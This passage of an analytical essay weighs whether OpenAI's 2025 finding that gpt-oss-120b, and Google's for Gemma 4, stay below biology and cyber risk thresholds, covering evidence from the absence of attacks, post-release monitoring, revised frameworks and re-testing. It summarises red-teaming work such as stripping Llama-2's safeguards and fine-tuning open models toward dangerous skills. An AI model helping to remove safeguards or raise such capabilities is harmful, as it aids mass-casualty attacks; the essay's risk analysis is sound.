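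The lack of a known catastrophe also can't replace the tests. Someone who began with Greenblatt's 25% chance that gpt-oss-120b is High would be 75% confident that it is below that threshold. Under the original biology assumptions, the lack of a known catastrophe would raise that confidence only to 75.1%. Gemma 4 has been available for about half as long as gpt-oss, so under the same assumptions this evidence would be even weaker for it.

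### Why biology and cyber differ

A criminal with a useful hacking tool can try it on many companies in a week without leaving home, but somebody who wants to release a pathogen has to obtain materials, make the agent and spread it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) stresses that information is only one part of this process, and that no harm can occur until somebody has physically tested and released the agent. Even with a fully equipped laboratory, most novices in the laboratory trial hadn't completed the core tasks after eight weeks.

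This delay shortens the period that counts as evidence. If preparing a biological attack takes a year, only people who began within four months of gpt-oss's release could have attacked by month 16. In the example, that would cut the already tiny gain in confidence by about three-quarters. The one-year figure is also illustrative, but some delay is almost certain.

#### Noticing an attack

A large cyberattack usually disrupts something people depend on, though data theft can go unnoticed. A biological attack may be hard to recognise. *From pandemics to preparedness* describes the possibility of engineered viruses whose victims seem to have died naturally.

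Even known cases often reach researchers late. The Maryland team searched as far back as January 2000 for events it had missed or that had come to light since its previous search. Reporting also varies greatly between countries. The database holds 24 events from China in 35 years. Of these, 22 are from 1998, when the Chinese government attributed them all to one group. In a companion database of individual attackers and would-be attackers, about 35% operated in the United States, which Binder thinks is mostly because the American justice system is relatively open. If a plot involving an AI model were foiled in a more secretive country, the public might never learn of it.

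Reporting on AI incidents has similar gaps. In March 2026, the US standards agency NIST (2026) published the results of three workshops and a literature review on monitoring AI systems after release. Workshop participants said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage and that companies have little incentive to report incidents. One paper in the review points to the lack of a central body to receive reports.

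#### Tracing it to a model

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that the developer of an open-weight model cannot observe how it is used or trace a case of misuse to its source. But the attacker's computer may still hold evidence. If police arrested someone for making a pathogen and seized an unencrypted laptop, they might find the model and the questions the suspect had asked it.

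Such evidence is harder to get in cyber, because many attackers work from countries that won't arrest them. Sometimes the attack itself contains a clue, as when investigators found the name of an open Qwen model inside Russian malware. But malware has to include a clue like that only if it calls the model while it runs. If an attacker used gpt-oss beforehand to find a flaw, the finished attack may contain no sign of it. A 75% chance of tracing may therefore be too high for the skilled attackers who matter most to OpenAI's cyber threshold.

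#### Other models

Attackers can use models other than gpt-oss. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable safety evaluations. Attackers can also use closed models if they are willing to risk being noticed. If most attackers prefer other models, gpt-oss could be above the threshold without having caused a known catastrophe.

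Looking at similar models together avoids part of this problem. If gpt-oss were above the biological threshold, its closest rivals of August 2025 probably would be too, since they did about as well on most of OpenAI's tests. The lack of an attack traced to any of these models is slightly better evidence than the lack of one traced to gpt-oss alone. The improvement is small because the number of would-be attackers doesn't grow with the number of models. In the biology example, even if every attacker used one of these models, the chance of a traced attack would be 5% a year, and confidence would reach only 90.6%.

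OpenAI's fine-tuning claim is even harder to test this way. The lack of attacks supports it only if someone with harmful intentions has trained gpt-oss to be better at biology or hacking, or has obtained a copy from someone who did. Nobody knows whether that has happened. If it hasn't, there would be no attacks using such a copy, however capable it might be.

### Forecasts that silence does count against

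The argument from silence works much better against predictions of rapid and widespread harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that AI assistants could give far more people the skills for bioterrorism, "thereby increasing the risks by orders of magnitude", but it gives no date and is about AI assistants in general. The argument would work better against a more specific prediction, such as one made in August 2025 that gpt-oss would quickly multiply biological attacks by ten, to about eight a year.

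Even if investigators traced only one attack in ten to the model, about one traced case would be expected in 16 months, and the chance of seeing none would be about 34%. Someone who had given this prediction a 10% chance should now give it less than 4%. The record almost rules out a hundredfold increase. Anyone who expected a wave of AI-assisted bioterrorism within a year of the release was wrong, and people who dismissed that fear deserve some credit.

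Most serious warnings were more careful. Gopal and colleagues wrote one of the best known, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023). They removed the safeguards from Meta's open model Llama-2-70B and found that it would then help users who said they wanted to cause mass death. They concluded that releasing the weights of sufficiently powerful future models "will trigger the proliferation of capabilities sufficient to acquire weapons of mass destruction".

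Although the forecast uses the word "will", it has no date and applies only to models that are powerful enough. It also concerns the spread of a capability, which many people could have without anyone using it. The lack of a known catastrophe since August 2025 is therefore weak evidence against it. Kapoor and colleagues raise a better objection in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which is that Gopal and colleagues didn't compare the model with what people could already find on the internet. Without that comparison, nobody can work out how many additional attacks to expect.

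### Could anyone monitor open models after release?

Better monitoring would make the lack of a known catastrophe more informative, because somebody would be more likely to notice misuse and identify the model. Tse and colleagues, at the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese open-model developer Z.AI, suggest several indirect methods. Developers could look for patterns of abuse on comparable closed models and examine modified copies on public sites. Companies could share warnings about incidents, and download sites could check who their users are. Tse and colleagues accept that these methods would still leave developers unable to see some uses of their models.

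*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests collecting download counts from the sites that host models, and user or query counts from the companies that run models for customers.

Other methods are meant to identify the model itself. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks, which are hidden signals in a model's weights or output, and heritage inference, which means working out whether one model descends from another. After an arrest or a server seizure, investigators could use heritage inference to check whether a renamed model came from gpt-oss or Gemma.

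| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for abuse of similar closed models | The kinds of harm people are attempting | Anyone who uses only a private copy |
| Testing public modified copies | Lost refusals or added dangerous skills | Copies that nobody publishes |
| Usage figures from hosts | How many people use a model, and where | The purpose of a download, and all local use |
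| Identity checks at download sites | Who obtained a model from the site | Anyone who gets it from somebody else |
| Shared incident warnings | Similar attacks on different victims | Attacks that victims don't notice or report |
| Watermarks | Which model produced a text, or which model a copy came from | Copies whose owners have altered or removed the signal |
| Heritage inference | The origin of a model that investigators have recovered | Models they never find, and many merged ones |

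It is too late to use several of these methods on gpt-oss. Identity checks can't cover copies people have already downloaded, and OpenAI can't add a watermark to them. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance tools in the reports for gpt-oss or Gemma 3, though the companies may have used some without saying so. Even if they did, compressing or fine-tuning a model can make current watermarks undetectable. Heritage inference requires no preparation by the developer, but current methods would need millions of comparisons to cover all of Hugging Face.

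Testing public copies is probably the most useful of these methods for checking OpenAI's claims, because it could find a dangerous copy before anyone used it.

Failed plots are another source of evidence. About 130 events in the Maryland database involved a biological agent, but only 28 reached an attempted attack. Binder suggests that abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' abilities than successful attacks do. For each of these plots, police could publish which AI model the suspect had used, if any, and whether its advice was correct, leaving out the dangerous details. If several suspects had relied on an uncensored gpt-oss and all failed at the laboratory work, that would be better evidence that the model is below High than several more years without an attack.

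## Whether a below-threshold finding stays true

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b in the summer of 2025. The weights haven't changed since, but a finding that was correct then could mislead readers now. People learn to get more out of the same weights, which could undermine OpenAI's fine-tuning claim. Developers also rewrite their thresholds, which changes what "below" means for both gpt-oss and Gemma. Newer open models overtake the ones a developer used for comparison, but this changes only the marginal risk.

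### Better methods, same weights

Wallace and colleagues wanted their tests to show "the ceiling for adversarial misuse" of gpt-oss, but accepted that they might have fallen short of it. On 28 May 2026, nearly ten months after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with AI laws in California and the EU. OpenAI is more careful there, and treats a single round of elicitation on a frontier model as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving (OpenAI, 2026).

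Some parts of the original test are now outdated. OpenAI's researchers used o3 to plant errors in laboratory protocols, then trained gpt-oss to find them. o3 was worse than the experts at troubleshooting, so its examples may have been poor training data. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform doctorate-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting. Someone repeating the exercise could have one of these models write the examples and explain the answers, which it would be unlikely to refuse because the protocols are ordinary. Nobody appears to have published such an attempt with gpt-oss. It might fail, because a smaller model can't always learn what a larger one can do.

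The assumption about an attacker's budget also becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper. Wallace and colleagues allowed for a seven-figure sum, which would buy twice as much training if the price of computing halved.

If somebody produced a version of gpt-oss-120b in 2027 that reached the High threshold, the weights would have had that potential since August 2025, and OpenAI would have been wrong about what attackers could do. Google acknowledges this general problem in a note on AI research abilities, warning that others "may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than we put into assessing risk". Google doesn't expect outsiders to outdo it in AI research, but it doesn't say the same about biology or cyber.

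This matters more for judging whether OpenAI was right than for public safety. An attacker with money and skill would probably get further by starting from a newer open model than by trying to make gpt-oss more capable, unless they need a model that runs on a single processor.

### Thresholds that move

Google revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* two weeks after it released Gemma 4. The two versions compare as follows:

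| | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) for CBRN and cyber | Severe harm | Same wording |
| Lower "Tracked Capability Level" | None | Added for CBRN, but not for cyber |
| Recommended security for weights at those CCLs | Level 2 | Level 2+, with more protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals |
| Response if a model sets off an alert but is still far from the CCL | May add further assessments | May update the alert threshold |
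| When a later version of a model needs a new assessment | It has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better | The same, but only if the change could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable |
| Yearly duty | Update the framework | Review the framework |

A model reaches the new CBRN level if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". Gemma 4 could therefore be below the CCL and still reach a level that didn't exist when it came out. Google found in 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached no CCL, but this is weaker evidence that Gemma is below the new, lower level than that it is below the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro gave people with little training minimal help, which is somewhat reassuring.

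Updating an alert threshold is reasonable once models solve nearly all of an old test, as Gemini 3 Pro did with Google's hardest cyber challenges. But because the threshold can change, a statement that a model is below it means little without a date.

OpenAI's thresholds have been steadier. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which was in force when gpt-oss came out, measures High capability in biology against "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". A model that helps novices well beyond those tools counts as High even if other open models give the same help, so rival models can't raise the threshold.

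The cyber threshold has no such date. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. "Existing" might refer to the bottlenecks that attackers faced before AI or to those that remain when OpenAI runs the test. Under the second reading, gpt-oss would move further from High whenever another tool removed a bottleneck. The first reading seems more likely, because OpenAI chooses its risk categories by asking what people could do without frontier AI, and again gives 2021 as its example.

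The May 2026 document keeps the biology wording almost unchanged but adds examples. One is information that "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting", which supports the weight OpenAI gave to gpt-oss's failures on laboratory protocols. For cyber, OpenAI now refers to substantial help for "small organizations", which the 2025 threshold didn't mention. The 2025 framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the newer document includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own decisions, so the lower figures don't replace the standard it applied to gpt-oss.

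Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached or reached the Critical level, which is above High. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gives no new thresholds and deals mostly with containing and monitoring models during training, which does not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

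OpenAI could also change its tests without revising the framework. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the 2025 version doesn't discuss the details of OpenAI's capability evaluations. OpenAI hasn't published the passing scores either, so a new finding of "below High" might be based on a different standard from the one used in August 2025.

### How small steps could reach High

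The marginal risk of gpt-oss has probably fallen since its release, because attackers without it could now use stronger open models, such as Kimi K3. But gpt-oss is as capable as it was at release, so its absolute risk would fall only if defences improved, for example if software makers fixed the flaws it could find.

Rivals' releases can also affect what a developer releases. Fortune (2025) reported that under the revised Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if another laboratory had already released a similar one. Its earlier policy ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

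Wallace and colleagues saw where this could lead. They warn that a series of open releases could push the frontier to High or Critical "even without any clear step change improvements", and they therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A made-up scale shows how this could happen. Suppose that:

- a score of 100 marks High, and the best open model scores 70;
- developers count an advance as significant only if it is more than 5 points above the best existing open model;
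- each new model gains exactly 5 points;
- skilled attackers can get 8 points more out of a model than its developer did.

| Model | Developer's score | Gain over the previous best | Score attackers can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70 | | 78 |
| Release 1 | 75 | 5 | 83 |
| Release 2 | 80 | 5 | 88 |
| Release 3 | 85 | 5 | 93 |
| Release 4 | 90 | 5 | 98 |
| Release 5 | 95 | 5 | 103 |
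| Release 6 | 100 | 5 | 108 |

At one release every four months, open models would go from a score of 70 to the High threshold in two years without any developer cheating or making a significant advance. Each step may be too small to detect, since some of OpenAI's real tests had margins of error of several points.

An absolute limit of 100 would stop release 6, but attackers would already have a model at 103 from release 5. To prevent that, developers would need to set the limit at 92 to allow for the 8 points they missed. They could also keep measuring against the starting model. Release 2 would then count as a gain of 10 and exceed the limit for a significant advance.

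OpenAI applied an absolute test to gpt-oss as well as a comparative one, so it didn't make the mistake in this example. The weakness is the narrow margin, at least in biology, where the fine-tuned model scored close to o3 and o3 was close to the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues thought future releases would probably need new methods to stay safe, such as ways to stop users from training a model for particular tasks. They also called for investment in society's resilience to biological and cyber threats.

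### How far open models have come

Closed models have passed OpenAI's thresholds. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, before gpt-oss was released. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores on capture-the-flag cybersecurity challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. In January 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reported that the next coding models would be OpenAI's first at High in cyber, and in February OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that by August the company could no longer rule out Critical for an unreleased model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that level on 1 September.

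In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that open models were four months behind the frontier. AISI estimates four to eight months, based on outside data. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind on AISI's own cyber tests. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI doesn't name those models, so it is unclear whether gpt-oss was among them.

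Adding the four-to-seven-month lag to the date when a closed model reached High doesn't establish when an open model will reach it. For GPT-5.3-Codex, that calculation gives June to September 2026. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched GPT-5.3-Codex on 70 narrow cyber tasks, but that result doesn't make GLM-5.2 High.

An average lag across many skills can hide a longer lag in the skill that matters. If open models caught up at finding flaws after four months but at running a long attack only after ten, their average lag would be seven months, but they wouldn't reach a threshold that required both skills until month ten. AISI found a similar gap when it tested models on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where an attack takes 32 steps. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly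 seven months older. The network had no active defenders, so success there wouldn't have shown that a model could attack a "reasonably hardened" target.

OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a closed model as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. If an open model matches one of these closed models, that may mean only that the open model can't be ruled out either.

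AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't try special methods to improve their performance. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, so the cyber lag can't be used to estimate when an open model will match ChatGPT Agent in biology. That comparison would be difficult anyway, because ChatGPT Agent is a complete product with its own tools.

No developer or government tester appears to have declared that an open-weight model has reached High or a CCL. The closest is the joint British and American finding that Kimi K3 could attack weakly defended company systems once given access. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards didn't block offensive work. Weakly defended systems fall short of the "reasonably hardened targets" in OpenAI's definition, but a model can also meet that definition by automating the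 discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, which doesn't require a hardened network. Some individuals have made stronger claims than the institutes, such as David Manheim on bioterrorism.

### Testing a model again after release

Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published repeat dangerous-capability tests of a gpt-oss or Gemma model after releasing it. Their policies rarely call for it. Google reassesses a model when it releases a new version with materially greater abilities. A discovery by outsiders about weights already released would not trigger this rule, although Google says it also learns from monitoring after release. Google replaced Gemma 4's weights to fix faults in tool use, which could matter for cyber tasks, but it doesn't seem to have published any check of whether the new weights were more dangerous.

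Under its policy, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed. It may also run lighter tests when it has reason to believe that a model's risk has changed, and it would have good reason if outsiders succeeded in enhancing gpt-oss. But the policy covers only models that meet certain legal definitions, and OpenAI doesn't say in it whether gpt-oss does.

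If gpt-oss-120b failed a re-test, OpenAI could not apply sandboxing, monitoring and the other measures in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) to copies people have already downloaded. It could warn governments and defenders, ask websites to remove the file, and ask companies that host the model to filter requests, which would stop some casual users. Google says it aims to inform the authorities if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. A Gemma model that failed a re-test could well meet those conditions.

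A failure would also weaken the case for Meta's and Reflection AI's open models. Their comparisons with gpt-oss-120b would still be accurate, but being no worse than gpt-oss would no longer be reassuring. OpenAI and Google could still apply what they learned to their next open models, because they can withhold those weights.

To find out whether OpenAI's finding has aged, a laboratory could run four sets of tests and publish each with its date:

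| Model | Method | Criteria | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI's from 2025 | 2025 | Whether the original result holds up |
| gpt-oss-120b | Best available now | 2025 | The effect of better elicitation |
| gpt-oss-120b | Best available now | Current | The effect of revised thresholds |
| Today's leading open models | Best available now | Current | How much risk gpt-oss still adds |

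The original gpt-oss weights can't have memorised a test written after OpenAI trained them, but a copy with a browser could look up the answers, so the testers would have to block access to them. For Gemma 4, the first run would be the baseline for later ones, and the testers should record the exact version of the weights. Before the tests began, both developers would need to publish which results would count as crossing a threshold. Otherwise outsiders could see how a score had changed since 2025 but not whether the model had crossed a threshold.
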